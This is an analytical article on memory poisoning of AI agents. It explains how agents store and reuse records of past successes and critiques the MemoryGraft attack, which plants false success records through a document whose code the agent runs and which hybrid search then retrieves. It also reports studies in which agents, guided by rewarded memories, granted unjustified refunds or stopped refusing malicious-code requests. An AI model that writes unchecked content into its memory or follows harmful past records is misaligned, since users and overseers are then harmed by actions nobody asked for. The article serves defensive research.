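# Planted success records in the procedural memory of AI agents

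## How agents store successful work and use it again

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task in steps and can use tools such as code, files or web pages. Many agents have a long-term memory, which they can read in later sessions. Some use it to store records of finished tasks, with the user's request, the steps the agent took and the outcome. When a similar request comes in, the model receives the record of the earlier success as an example to follow.

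This reuse helps with repeated work, but it also gives attackers a target. In memory poisoning, an attacker gets content of their choosing into an agent's long-term memory. One form uses a planted experience, a record that the attacker has shaped and that passes for a genuine past success. An agent that follows such a record may do ordinary tasks the attacker's way long after the attacker has left. Srivastava and He (2025) described such an attack in *MemoryGraft* and called it grafting. Whether it can work depends on how the agent stores and retrieves genuine successes.

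In a harmless case, a company's data-analysis agent receives the request "clean the customer file". It loads the file, compares the column names with the expected ones, rewrites the dates in one format, removes rows that repeat an email address, counts the rows before and after, and saves a new copy that satisfies the user.

### Facts, experience records and skills

The agent could keep several things from that job. Factual memory holds statements about the user or the world, for example that this company writes its dates day first. An experience record holds the request, the steps in order, and the outcome. A skill is a reusable procedure that the agent distils from one or more experience records and stores separately. It might be a page of instructions headed "cleaning a contact list", with no mention of the original file.

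A skill can leave out important details from the record it was based on. The record shows that the agent applied its email rule to a list of customers, where each row is one person. The skill may say only to delete rows with a repeated email address. If the agent then follows it on a file of orders, it will delete all but one order for each customer. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) warn in *Always-On Agents*, a survey of agents with persistent memory, that an agent can replay a skill from one success in a situation that the skill no longer fits, and that systems rarely re-examine where a stored item came from or how far it applies.

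Terminology varies between papers. *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the psychological terms semantic memory (facts), episodic memory (experience records) and procedural memory (skills and routines). *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026), which introduced the MPBench test set, also reserves "procedural memory" for skills. A broader sense, stored ways of doing tasks, also includes experience records that an agent reuses as examples. The broader sense is more useful for discussing planted successes because both records and skills can contain a bad procedure.

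### The retrieve, act and store loop

Srivastava and He formalize the cycle for agents such as DataInterpreter, the data-analysis agent of the MetaGPT software framework. Here, q is the new request and M is the memory store. Each record in M pairs a past request with its trace R of reasoning and actions.

1. A request q arrives, say "tidy up the supplier contact list".
2. The software searches M for records that resemble q. The result is Retr(q) = {(q₁, R₁), …, (qₖ, Rₖ)}, where k is the number of records the search may return. The customer-file record is among them.
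3. The retrieved records enter the prompt as demonstrations, meaning worked examples that the model reads along with the new request.
4. The agent carries out the task and produces a new trace R.
5. A test, a person or another model judges the result.
6. If the verdict is success, the software stores the new pair: M ← M ∪ {(q, R)}. In words, the memory becomes the old memory plus this one record.

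The model's weights don't change. The agent learns only through the text that step 3 adds to the prompt, and the design relies on the model copying that text fairly closely.

The storage rule doesn't provide for deleting records. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025) treats adding and deleting records as separate decisions, and an agent that only adds records keeps its early ones permanently. Reusing a record also creates new ones. Once the agent has cleaned the supplier list by following the record of the customer file job, it stores the supplier job as a record too, and it may retrieve both for the next contact list.

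Step 5 is the only check in the loop, and it tests whether the task got done. Nothing checks the record again when the agent retrieves it. If the agent had skipped the row count and still produced a tidy file, the run would probably have passed, and the shorter procedure would have gone into M as a success.

### How the search decides what is similar

Step 2 usually uses one or both of two methods. The first, BM25, scores a record by the words it shares with the request. A rare word such as "supplier" counts for more than a common one such as "the". Each repetition of a word adds less to the score than the one before, and a correction for length keeps long records from scoring higher just because they contain more words. BM25 would do badly on the running example, because "clean the customer file" and "tidy up the supplier contact list" share only the word "the".

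Embedding similarity is better than keyword search, such as BM25, at matching related tasks described in different words. A separate model turns each text into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with related meanings get lists that point in nearly the same direction. The software then compares two lists u and v, usually by the cosine of the angle between them, u·v / (|u||v|), which is 1 when the directions coincide and near 0 when the texts have little in common. "Clean a customer file" and "tidy a supplier list" would get similar embeddings. In *Learning to Remember*, Han, Yu and colleagues (2026) class BM25 as "sparse" retrieval and embedding search as "dense" retrieval, and note that many systems combine the two.

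Hybrid systems differ in how they combine embedding search and keyword search. The agent in Srivastava and He's paper runs both searches and keeps every record that ranks in the top k of either one. If k were 3, the prompt would receive between three and six records. OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, blends the scores from the two searches. According to lin-guanguo's *OpenClaw Memory System Research*, the weights are 0.7 for embedding similarity and 0.3 for keywords, so a record that scores 0.8 on embedding similarity and 0.5 on keywords gets a combined score of 0.71.

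All of these numbers come from comparing one text with another, so they don't measure whether a record is true or safe. If M held two copies of the customer-file record that differed only in whether they included the row count, their scores against the supplier request would hardly differ. The scores would also be the same no matter who had written the steps down or whether anyone had ever run them. Srivastava and He observe that, in practice, agents end up using similarity as a substitute for reliability.

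### Voyager, ExpeL and Agent Workflow Memory

Researchers introduced this design in 2023 to help agents improve without retraining. In *Voyager*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 play the video game Minecraft by writing small programs. When a second GPT-4 instance, acting as critic, confirmed that a program had completed its task, Voyager added the program to a skill library. For each new task, the system retrieved the five skills whose descriptions had the closest embeddings.

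The library mostly saved time, though the samples are small. In a fresh Minecraft world, Voyager with its library made a diamond pickaxe in all three runs, after an average of 19 rounds of prompting. Without the library, it succeeded in two of three runs, after an average of 36 rounds. Wang and colleagues also gave the library to AutoGPT, a different agent that had failed all four unseen tasks without it. With the library, AutoGPT completed three of the four at least once. Procedures written by one agent can therefore change what another agent is able to do.

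The agent in *ExpeL* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2023) stored both past attempts and general lessons. It practised on training tasks, retried its failures and collected the attempts in a pool. A model then compared successes with failures and drew up a list of general insights. The agent got one try at each new task, with a prompt that included these insights and the past successes whose task descriptions had the most similar embeddings. Zhao and colleagues chose successes by task similarity because, they say, if a similar success exists, the agent "only needs to closely imitate" it.

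Zhao and colleagues note that even successful attempts can be suboptimal and lead to misleading insights, so their system scores each insight. The score starts at two, rises when the model upvotes or edits the insight, and falls when the model downvotes it. The system drops the insight when its score reaches zero. The raw successes used as demonstrations have no such score, and the system selects them for the prompt by similarity alone.

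ExpeL and Voyager also both retrieve records by searching task descriptions, and the agent then uses the steps or code stored with the description. This matters for planted records because the part of a record that determines whether it is retrieved is separate from the part that changes what the agent does.

*Agent Workflow Memory* (2024) made turning records into skills an explicit operation for agents that navigate websites. An experience e consists of an instruction q and a series of steps, where each step p = (o, a) pairs what the agent observed with what it did. An induction module I takes a set of experiences E and produces a set of workflows W, which the system adds to memory as guidance. After cleaning ten contact lists, the data-analysis agent might hold ten experience records but only one workflow. *Auto-Dreamer* (2026) describes two later variants, Memp and ReasoningBank. Memp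 summarises past attempts into stepwise procedures and can revise them as new evidence comes in. ReasoningBank stores the reasoning and key decision points of earlier attempts.

### How OpenClaw and Hermes store procedures

In 2026, agents that people install on their own machines keep much of this in ordinary text files. OpenClaw stores its memory as Markdown files in the agent's workspace. The model keeps only what is saved to disk, according to OpenSkyNet's *Memory*, a mirror of OpenClaw's documentation. One file holds durable facts, decisions and preferences, and dated files hold running notes. The agent uses a search tool to read older material. OpenClaw also loads skills, which users can share through a marketplace called ClawHub, but the release that Dash and colleagues tested did not create new skills from its own finished tasks.

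Hermes, an open-source agent from Nous Research, creates skills when it solves hard problems. Nous Research calls skills "procedural memory." The agent's skills are stored in the same folder as those that ship with the software and those that users download, and Nous Research's *Skills System* states that the agent can modify or delete any of them. Hermes loads a skill only when it seems relevant to the task.

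Its general memory consists of two short files, the agent's notes (at most 2,200 characters) and the user's profile (at most 1,375), which go into the prompt at the start of every session without any search. Nous Research's *work with skills* describes skills as covering how to do things and memory as covering what things are. But Nous Research's *Persistent Memory* lists diary entries on completed tasks and techniques that worked among the things that belong in the agent's notes. A lesson from the customer file could therefore be stored as a skill or in the agent's notes. If it went into the notes, the agent would see it in every later session, including those that have nothing to do with data.

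After a turn, a background review in Hermes may save a memory or change a skill. By default, it does not ask the user first. Nous Research provides a setting that holds memory writes for approval and a scan that blocks memory entries matching known attack patterns.

### Four ways content gets written to memory

Dash and colleagues classify memory writes by what triggers them and what determines the stored text. The system prompt in the table is the standing text that a developer gives the model before any conversation.

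| Route | What starts the write | What determines the text | In the running example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit instruction | Words that tell the agent to save something | The instruction itself | The user asks the agent to remember that dates are day first |
| Standing policy in the system prompt | Any content that seems to fit a rule such as "save relevant information" | The model's judgement | The agent reads a note on the file's columns and saves that phone numbers lack country codes |
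| Summary of a long session | The session ends or fills the model's context limit | A summarising prompt and the model | An afternoon of cleaning shrinks to a few lines |
| Finished task into procedure | A new workflow, a recovery from an error, a correction by the user, or a success | The model's judgement that the work is reusable | The agent writes the "cleaning a contact list" skill |

Only an explicit instruction fixes the stored content in advance. On the other routes, the model chooses what to keep, so the resulting sentence may be stored before anyone has seen it. Descriptions of the same product can also differ. Dash and colleagues treat Hermes's 2,200-character limit as the point at which summarising starts, whereas Nous Research documents that memory is not compacted automatically. Instead, a write over the limit returns an error, and the agent has to merge or remove entries before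 trying again. They may be describing different versions.

The rule M ← M ∪ {(q, R)} fits none of the rows exactly. It runs when a task is finished, but it saves the raw record rather than a procedure. Dash and colleagues classify fabricated records of past tasks under the standing policy, arguing that an agent stores them because they look like experience worth keeping.

### Prompt injection and triggers

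All four routes can carry text from outside, because an agent's working context mixes the user's words with files, web pages and tool output. In prompt injection, an attacker exploits this mixture by placing instructions in material the model will read, and the model follows them as if they came from its user or developer. The injected text has to be in the context every time it takes effect, whereas memory poisoning, as Dash and colleagues point out, needs only one successful write. An attacker can use injection to make that write but doesn't have to, because a false account of a past success may contain no instructions.

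A trigger is a special word or phrase that must appear in a later request for an attack to take effect. AgentPoison, an earlier attack that Srivastava and He compare with their own, searches for triggers that make the agent retrieve poisoned demonstrations from memory whenever a user's request contains them. A trigger-free attack takes effect on ordinary requests because they resemble the planted record, so the agent's memory search retrieves it, just as it retrieved the customer file when someone asked for a tidy supplier list.

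## Studies of agents copying past work when nobody attacks them

A planted record has an effect only if the agent retrieves it and then follows it. Srivastava and He assume that the agent will follow it, and call this tendency the "semantic imitation heuristic". Other researchers have measured this imitation in agents that nobody was attacking, and found that how closely the agents followed their records depended on the form of the record and on the task.

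Xiong, Lin and colleagues did the most detailed of this work in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, using three agents that ran mostly on GPT-4o-mini:

- EHRAgent writes code to answer clinicians' questions about hospital records (2,392 tasks, four retrieved records per task).
- AgentDriver predicts a car's path over the next three seconds (2,000 tasks, one retrieved record). A prediction succeeds if its average distance from the true path is below 2.5.
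- CIC-IoT Agent reads measurements of network traffic and names the type of attack (1,200 tasks, three retrieved records).

### Four policies for storing finished tasks

AgentDriver started with 180 records and the other two agents with 100 each. The first policy, fixed memory, added no records. The second stored every finished task. The third stored the results that a language model judged good enough. The fourth, a strict filter that Xiong and colleagues used to simulate a human reviewer, stored a result only if it agreed with the known right answer.

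The table gives the percentage of tasks each agent got right, with the final number of records in brackets.

| Policy | EHRAgent | AgentDriver | CIC-IoT Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed memory | 16.89 (100) | 40.53 (180) | 60.25 (100) |
| Store everything | 13.04 (2,411) | 32.48 (2,125) | 60.00 (1,300) |
| Model as filter | 31.35 (1,881) | 37.03 (1,161) | 60.67 (1,083) |
| Strict filter | 38.86 (1,012) | 50.94 (1,178) | 63.33 (860) |

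Storing everything was worse than keeping the memory fixed, though only by a quarter of a point on CIC-IoT Agent. Storing selectively, with either of the two filters, usually helped. The exception was AgentDriver, where the model filter did worse than fixed memory.

On AgentDriver the two filters ended up with almost the same number of records, so the 14-point gap between them must come from which records they kept. Part of the reason may be that the model was given a looser standard. It was prompted to check whether the path headed roughly towards the goal, stayed in the drivable area and avoided collisions, and a path can meet all three conditions and still be far from the right one. The strict filter needs the right answer in advance, which an agent in real use seldom has.

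### The experience-following property

Xiong and colleagues explain these differences by an agent's tendency to produce output similar to that in a retrieved record when the new request closely resembles the one in the record. They call this the experience-following property. They measured both similarities for each task and plotted the running averages. Output similarity rose with input similarity, and on AgentDriver the pattern also held for GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.

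For EHRAgent, Xiong and colleagues used a plagiarism detector for code to compare the new program with the one in the closest retrieved record, which is a sensible measure of copying. For AgentDriver, the appendix defines output similarity as exp(−γ‖v₁ − v₂‖²) with γ = 1, where v₁ and v₂ are the predicted path and the true path. This equals 1 when the paths coincide and falls towards 0 as they separate. If they computed similarity this way, the AgentDriver plot shows the agent becoming more accurate and does not directly measure copying, but the definition may just be a mistake in the appendix.

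Even with a perfect measure, the correlation wouldn't prove that the record caused the output. Nearly identical questions usually have nearly identical answers, so a competent agent with no memory would also produce something close to the old record. Running averages add to the problem because anything else that drifts as the store fills will appear in both curves. Showing causation requires changing the record while keeping everything else the same.

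### Error propagation

Xiong and colleagues used AgentDriver to study error propagation, in which an agent retrieves a flawed record, repeats the flaw, and stores the result, which can then mislead it on the next similar task. For each storage policy, they ran a second version that retrieved the same records for each task but replaced the agent's output in those records with the true path.

The version with true paths did better from the start. Under the store-everything policy and the model filter, the gap widened during the run. With the strict filter, the gap closed, and after about 2,000 tasks the agent did slightly better with its own records than with the true paths. Since the tasks and the retrieved requests were the same in both versions, the difference must have come from the content of the records.

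A second test added random noise to the paths in AgentDriver's initial memory. Performance dropped quickly within 500 tasks even when the agent stored nothing new, so bad records do harm without any feedback loop. Both tests used AgentDriver, the only one of the three agents that retrieves a single record. A path is also easy to copy, so the effect could be weaker for an agent that reads four examples and writes a program.

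The speed at which an agent's own errors spread is neither an upper nor a lower limit for planted ones. When EHRAgent stored everything, it answered 13% of questions correctly, so roughly 87% of what it added was wrong. An attacker would normally have far fewer records to work with, but could choose an error that passes the success check and attach it to a common kind of request, whereas the agent's own errors aren't targeted.

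Deleting a bad record may not remove the fault either. If a model draws general rules from runs guided by a faulty rule, the fault can return in a new rule. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) calls this error reproduction and tries to limit it with a memory design named Anti-Persistence.

### Misaligned replay, and which records to delete

Agents don't always copy a stored record, even when its request is similar to the new one. Xiong and colleagues use the term "misaligned experience replay" for cases where the two requests are similar but the agent's output is quite different from the stored output. They suggest that such records give the agent little guidance, so it relies on its own reasoning.

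They tested three rules for deleting records:

- Periodic deletion removes a record that the agent has hardly retrieved in a recent window. For EHRAgent the window was 200 tasks, and a record had to go if the agent hadn't used it once.
- History-based deletion scores a record by how well the agent did on the later tasks that used it. After about five uses, a record with a poor average goes.
- Combined deletion uses both tests.

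The formula for combined deletion multiplies the results of the two tests, each of which gives 1 for "delete" and 0 for "keep". If the agents followed it literally, they would delete only records that failed both tests, and the store would be larger than under either rule alone. But in all six comparisons, the reported store is smaller than under either rule alone. Presumably the agents deleted any record that failed at least one test, which also fits the description in the text.

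With the strict filter, combined deletion raised EHRAgent's accuracy from 38.89% to 42.88% and cut its store from 1,012 records to 248. CIC-IoT Agent did best under history-based deletion alone, which raised its score from 63.33% to 67.67%. AgentDriver hardly changed. History-based deletion was risky when the model did the judging. CIC-IoT Agent's score fell from 60.67% to 53.08%, because a model that misjudges results also deletes good records.

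History-based deletion, like the success check at storage, depends only on whether tasks succeeded, so it would keep a record that skips a safety step but still completes the task.

### What happens when researchers empty, shuffle or replace the records

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*, ran the broadest set of tests that deliberately alter memory. They tested four memory systems, including ExpeL and ReasoningBank, with 13 models on nine sets of tasks. They tested raw experience records separately from the short lessons the systems distil from them.

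They altered the raw records in three ways: emptying them but leaving the introductory line, shuffling the steps, or substituting records from unrelated tasks. Performance fell sharply on most tasks when the records were empty or irrelevant, so the agents did need the content.

By contrast, performance mostly stayed the same when the researchers garbled the lessons, replaced them with irrelevant advice, or filled the space with meaningless symbols. The pattern was similar in ReasoningBank, which supplies only lessons, so interference from the full records doesn't seem to explain the result. Removing the lessons lowered success on all four groups of web tasks, while scrambling their content made little difference. Having a block of advice in the prompt seems to help, whatever the advice is. Larger models did better overall but were no more sensitive to the content of the lessons.

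Zhao, Wang and colleagues also estimated how much each part of the prompt contributed to the output of Qwen3-32B, an open model. The lessons contributed little, and the raw records contributed a moderate and steady amount. The steps of the current task contributed the most in the model's later layers.

Even the raw records hardly affected scores on questions that mainly test knowledge, where a model that can answer without help has little need to copy. ExpeL with the same model scored 62 on one set of 100 questions with its records intact, 65 with them emptied and 63 with irrelevant ones. On a second set it scored 48, 43 and 47, respectively.

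This is good evidence that agents depend on full records, and weaker evidence that they ignore lessons. Gibberish and off-topic advice are easy to disregard. A fluent, relevant lesson that happens to be wrong is a different thing, and the same study has cases of it. The researchers collected web tasks that the agent completed without lessons and failed with them, and sorted the failures into three causes:

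- The lesson drew the agent away from what the user had asked for. This accounted for 62% to 79% of such failures with Qwen3-32B.
- The agent relied on a page layout or workflow from the lesson that didn't match the live page. With Gemini 2.5 Flash this was 27% to 33%.
- The agent assumed that something must be there or must work, and skipped checking. This was half of Gemini 2.5 Flash's failures on map tasks.

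These are shares of the failures, so they don't measure how often lessons mislead. The lessons were also short, with at most five sentences of insight per item in ReasoningBank. A skill that lists steps in order might behave more like a raw record.

Coding agents seem to copy past work less closely. According to *REM* (2026), which studies experience memory for such agents, they reuse only about a quarter of the identifiers (names in the code) in a raw record and about half of those in a prose summary. Simply giving an agent the correct past experience did not change the share of problems it solved. The same memory helped moderately capable agents but hurt the strongest ones.

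*Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) recommends keeping the original records as a more robust default than lessons. This could also help an attacker, because original records are the form of memory that agents rely on most.

### A shopping procedure in changed tasks

*Procedural Memory Under Change* (Cao, 2026) tested what a model does with a stored procedure that no longer fits the task. The procedure for buying almonds and rice crackers as cheaply as possible was to search for each product, take the cheapest valid item, and add up the prices. This gives the wrong answer if the shop offers a discount on a particular pair of items.

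Cao wrote pairs of tasks around four kinds of mismatch. In the first, the quantities changed. In the second, the products came as a complete table, so there was nothing to search for. In the third, a discount applied to a pair other than the two cheapest items, and in the fourth, the model had to work out from product labels which pair earned the discount. The small model qwen3:8b answered each task four times, with the original procedure, a paraphrase, a version adapted to tables, and no procedure, giving 32 answers in total. Cao defined in advance what would count as an error caused by the old procedure, such as answering $8 for the two cheapest items when the discounted pair cost $7.

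None of these errors appeared. The model applied the discount every time, with or without a procedure.

In two earlier tasks, though, a procedure may have misled the model. The first, in a pilot, was to buy four units of almonds and three of rice crackers. With no procedure, the model found the right total of $20.00. With either the original procedure or the table-adapted one, it chose almonds at $7.40 instead of $3.20, for a total of $36.80. The table-adapted procedure told the model to take the lowest price, so the model wasn't just obeying an outdated instruction. Cao ran 18 follow-up trials, which didn't explain the error. On one task in those trials, the model chose one item but used the price of another, and it did so only with the original procedure.

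The main result is a null result from a small test. Eight of the 32 answers involved no procedure, and in six more the task created no conflict, which leaves 18 where a procedure could have misled the model. Zero errors in 18 independent samples would still be compatible with a true error rate of about 15%, but these samples aren't independent, and Cao doesn't claim to estimate a rate. The tasks were also easy in the most important respect, because everything the model needed was in a short prompt, right next to the question. Cao suggests making that evidence harder to reach in the next test. The study also followed a shopping script through six versions of a website, but the script never loaded the stored procedure, so that part didn't test copying.

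### When past success outweighs the user's interest

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, studied whether ordinary experience can make an agent less safe. In their first memory experiment, a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B worked through 50 software problems three times and distilled strategies from them. The agent refused 99.4% of 160 requests to write malicious code before it had any memory, but only 54.4% with the strategies in its prompt. The share of requests counted as successful attacks rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. The remaining quarter of requests made with the strategies in the prompt ended in neither a refusal nor a successful attack.

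That is a very large drop for notes about fixing software, but the prompts differed in more than the notes. The second one also encouraged the model to learn from earlier successes and use them to complete the task. Nobody tested the same encouragement with an empty or irrelevant block of notes. Given how well ReasoningBank worked with scrambled lessons, the encouragement could account for much of the drop.

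In the second experiment, which is closer to the copying of past actions, Shao and colleagues wrote 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each came with three past successes and three past failures, arranged so that the action with the best record was bad for the user or the company. In customer service, for example, refunds had earned high ratings whether or not they were justified. Leading models of the time, including GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, took the bad action in more than 60% of cases. Without the memory, none of the models tested took it. GPT-5 had the lowest rate and Gemini 2.5 Pro the highest.

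Telling the models to treat memories as references and decide for themselves lowered the average from 71.8% to 51.4%. The same advice raised the coding agent's refusals from 54.4% to 66.9%. It helped in both experiments but did not restore the behaviour seen without memory.

Shao and colleagues also let a customer-service agent collect its own experience over 100 simulated conversations, and tested it on ten requests after every ten conversations. Its behaviour was stable until round 60 and then collapsed. Between rounds 50 and 60, it had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and begun to treat refunds as the way to get high ratings. The exact timing means little, because each test had only ten requests and only one run was reported, but one rewarded mistake does turn into a habit in the logs. The simulated customers may also not have been typical. The scoring prompt in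 the appendix comes from a sales scenario and gives high marks only to an agent that lies about its product, and it isn't clear which prompt the refund runs used.

The 40 written cases come closest to a planted success, because a person chose the records so that past success would point to a bad action. Shao and colleagues put those records straight into the prompt, but an attacker would have to get them into the store and then rely on the agent's search to retrieve them from among the genuine ones.

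## The MemoryGraft experiment and what it measured

In December 2025, Srivastava and He described MemoryGraft, an attack that plants false records of success in an agent's memory. The attacker leaves a document where the agent will read it. The false records end up in the agent's memory store, and the agent's own search retrieves them when someone asks for similar work. Srivastava and He tested the attack on DataInterpreter, MetaGPT's data-analysis agent. Ten of the 110 records in the store were planted, and they made up 47.9% of the records the search returned.

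That number is a count of search results, not the share of attacks that worked. The requests that produced it were also much closer to the planted records than ordinary requests would be.

### The attacker's aims and limits

The attacker is a malicious user who can only supply material that the agent would read anyway, such as an uploaded file or the README of a code repository. They can't edit the memory store directly, change the search settings, override the system prompt or intercept other users' requests. Within those limits, Srivastava and He give the attacker three aims:

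- **Retrieval.** For a harmless request, the search returns at least one planted record.
- **Changed behaviour.** The agent copies the unsafe pattern in that record, although nobody asked for anything unsafe.
- **Persistence.** This continues in later sessions, and for other users of the same store, with no further contact from the attacker.

The unsafe patterns are shortcuts, such as skipping validation, marking a job as successful whatever the result, running a script from an outside server, or sending data to an outside address. Uploading a customer table, which leaks the data, is much worse, for example, than republishing old results, which produces a misleading report.

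Earlier attacks on agent memory needed either a trigger, as AgentPoison does, or some conversation with the agent. In MINJA, the attacker poses as a normal user and sends a series of queries that lead the agent to store a malicious record. Srivastava and He claim that MemoryGraft is the first persistent, trigger-free attack that relies on an agent's tendency to copy its own successes. The claim is fairly narrow because, by their own account, CorruptRAG already needed only one poisoned text and no trigger, though it targeted the documents a model consults for knowledge rather than records of past tasks.

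### The five assumptions

The threat model, meaning the description of what the attacker can do and what the target is like, rests on five assumptions about the agent:

1. It has a long-term memory that lasts across sessions, with one index for keyword search and one for embeddings.
2. It trusts the records it retrieves and imitates their steps, without checking whether they are correct or where they came from.
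3. Its search ranks records by similarity, so a record written to resemble common requests will come up for many of them.
4. It keeps no provenance (a record of where a memory came from and what it was derived from), and nothing screens the records for safety.
5. It may run code that it finds in documents.

Anyone can check the assumptions about storage and search by reading the software. An agent's settings can determine whether it has long-term memory at all. MetaGPT's settings file, alexanderwu's *config2.py* (2024), turns long-term memory off by default, at least in a copy on Hugging Face. This doesn't refute the assumption, because that copy may differ from the version in the experiment, and the setting may not control the store that Srivastava and He describe.

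The attacker assumes that the agent will imitate the records it retrieves. This is an assumption about how a language model behaves, and changing the agent's behaviour depends mostly on it.

### From a document to a stored record

Srivastava and He wrote all 110 records themselves. A hundred give sound advice on topics such as data cleaning, modelling, validation and reporting, and help hide the other ten, which contain unsafe shortcuts but are labelled as validated and safe. Each record is a short question with a few lines of advice, so these "experiences" look more like handbook entries than traces of finished jobs.

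The records reach the agent through a note that contains code and is made to look like ordinary documentation. When the agent reads the note and runs the code, the code builds a memory store from the 110 records and saves it to disk in a shared location. The agent is supposed to search that store in later sessions.

This route bypasses the success check in the normal loop because the code writes the records directly to the store. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether a false success could pass that check.

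The attack also depends heavily on the agent running code from documents. An attacker who can get the agent to run such code can already do much of what the planted records are meant to achieve, because the code can send out data or change files without waiting for a similar request. Planting records still has advantages for the attacker, because the effect outlasts the session, looks like the agent's own choice and can reach other users. But stopping the agent from running code it finds in documents blocks this particular route, whatever its memory contains.

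Srivastava and He seem to hold their other experiments to a stricter standard. An appendix describes two that they left out of the main results:

- In the first, they put forged traces in a README, in the same format as the agent's own reasoning, to see whether the agent would carry out the commands in them. They left it out because it relied on the agent executing several lines of commands exactly as written.
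- In the second, a script printed the messages that DataInterpreter associates with success but did no real work. They left it out because it assumed an attacker who could execute arbitrary scripts and control the agent's output.

Srivastava and He contrast both experiments with their main attack, which they describe as needing "no privileged execution". But the main attack also needs the agent to run a block of code from a document, so the difference is hard to see. They mention "interesting failure modes" for the experiment with fake success messages but give no numbers. Those results would have been particularly useful because the experiment targeted the check that the main attack avoids.

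Srivastava and He also don't explain in the paper what directs DataInterpreter to the planted store. In the formal model, the agent's memory after the attack is M′ = M ∪ M_poison, its old memory plus the planted store, and every later instance of the agent loads M′ automatically. But the code saves the new store in its own location, where it has no effect until a program reads it. In the example on MetaGPT's *RAG Module* documentation page, the program restores a saved index from a location the developer has written into it. The paper links to a public code repository, which may show how DataInterpreter finds the new store. If the test program named the location, the retrieval figure would still be sound, but the experiment wouldn't fully support the claim that reading one document is enough to affect later sessions.

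The MemoryGraft paper also gives no write rate, the share of attempts in which the attacker's content ends up in the store. It says the code runs deterministically, but this only describes what happens after the agent decides to run it, not how often GPT-4o reads such a note and runs the code.

### How a record gets in through either of two searches

In the experiment, DataInterpreter retrieved every record that ranked in the top three of either the keyword or the embedding search (Retr(q) = Retr_lex(q) ∪ Retr_vec(q)). A planted record therefore needs to rank in the top three of only one search.

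The following table is an invented example. A user asks an agent to "check the supplier list for errors", and the agent's memory store holds six records.

| Stored request | Origin | Keyword rank | Embedding rank | Reaches the prompt? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check the supplier invoices | Genuine | 1 | 3 | Yes, through both |
| Merge two supplier lists | Genuine | 2 | 4 | Yes, through keywords |
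| Print the supplier list | Genuine | 3 | 6 | Yes, through keywords |
| Remove duplicate orders | Genuine | 4 | 5 | No |
| Clean the customer file | Genuine | 5 | 1 | Yes, through embeddings |
| Review a contact list quickly | Planted | 6 | 2 | Yes, through embeddings |

The planted record ranks last in the keyword search but still reaches the prompt. Keyword search alone would have excluded it, as would a rule requiring a record to be in the top three of both lists. In a system that blends the two scores, as OpenClaw does, the record's poor keyword score would at least have lowered its combined score.

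Srivastava and He argue that the union "significantly strengthens the attack". It never lowers the chance that at least one planted record reaches the prompt, because adding a second list removes nothing from the first. But they measure the share of retrieved records that are planted, and the union can lower that share by also letting in more genuine records. In the table, one of the five retrieved records is planted (20%), whereas embedding search alone would have retrieved three records, one of them planted (33%).

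The MemoryGraft experiment never ran either search alone, so the size of the effect of combining them is unknown, but the totals narrow the range. Twelve requests with two lists of three records each make 72 places, and the combined search returned 48 distinct records. If every list was full, the two searches agreed on two of their three records on average, and the second search added one record per request. Either search alone would then have returned 36 records, of which 11 to 23 were planted, giving a retrieval share between 31% and 64%. Combining the searches could therefore have raised the share or lowered it. Testing each search alone would have been easy, since MetaGPT can run them separately.

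### Working out the 47.9%

Srivastava and He call their measure the poisoned retrieval proportion. A plainer name is retrieval share, the share of retrieved records that are planted. If pᵢ is the number of planted records that the search returns for request i, and tᵢ is the number of all records it returns for that request, then over N requests

retrieval share = (p₁ + p₂ + … + p_N) / (t₁ + t₂ + … + t_N).

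The formula adds up the records from all requests before dividing, so a request that returns six records counts twice as much as one that returns three. Suppose one request returns three records, all planted, and another returns six, all genuine. The retrieval share is 3/9, or 33%, while the average of the two requests' shares is 50%.

In the experiment, N was 12, the search returned 48 records in total, and 23 of them were planted:

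23 / 48 = 0.479.

Ten of the 110 records in the store, or 9.1%, were planted, but they came up about 5.3 times as often as they would have by chance. A random draw of 48 records would have included about four planted ones.

The average request returned four records, about two of them planted. Without a count for each request, it is unclear how many requests brought at least one planted record into the prompt, which was the attacker's aim. Because a request can return at most six records, the 23 planted ones could have come from as few as four of the twelve requests or been spread over all of them. Srivastava and He say that planted records surfaced for several kinds of work, including schema validation, anonymization and reporting, so it is unlikely that only four requests returned them.

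The 47.9% figure hardly depends on the choice of language model. Srivastava and He ran DataInterpreter on GPT-4o, but they describe a search that compares the text of the request with the stored texts using BM25 and an embedding model. GPT-4o had to read the note and run its code. After that, replacing it with a much more or less careful model should leave the figure unchanged.

The size and makeup of the store matter much more. The code builds a store of 110 records, all written by the researchers, so the planted records were never ranked against records of an agent's real work. In a store as large as EHRAgent's, which passed 2,400 records when it kept everything, ten planted records would have to outrank many more genuine ones, some of them about nearly the same task. Srivastava and He mention that an attacker could compensate by planting more records, but they didn't test this.

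### The twelve requests

Random drawing is also a weak baseline. A search returns records that resemble the request, so how often it returns planted records depends on what people ask for. In the main text, Srivastava and He describe their twelve requests as common DataInterpreter work and "ordinary task conditions", but the requests, listed in full in the appendix, aren't ordinary.

Seven of the twelve requests explicitly ask the agent to take a shortcut: skip or bypass checks, run an outside script, reuse old results, remove fields that record consent, or send data without approval. The other five ask for ordinary work done quickly, so none of the twelve is a plain request such as "clean the customer file". The appendix states that the requests share the underlying intents of the planted records, such as putting speed before safety.

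The requests also match the planted records closely in detail. Each request has an obvious counterpart among the ten planted records, and two of those records are each the counterpart of two requests. One request contains four of the six words in its counterpart's question. If the search had found only the obvious counterpart for each request, planted records would still have made up 12 of the 48 retrieved, or 25%. The rest were probably retrieved because the planted records share words about speed and bypassing, so a request that uses such words tends to match several of them.

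The store's indexing adds to this. The keyword index in the MemoryGraft store covers the question and the advice together, so a request to skip a check can match the words of the unsafe procedure directly. The searches in Voyager and ExpeL cover only task descriptions. To explain why keyword search finds the planted records, Srivastava and He cite shared phrases such as "skip validation", which a user who wants the validation done wouldn't write.

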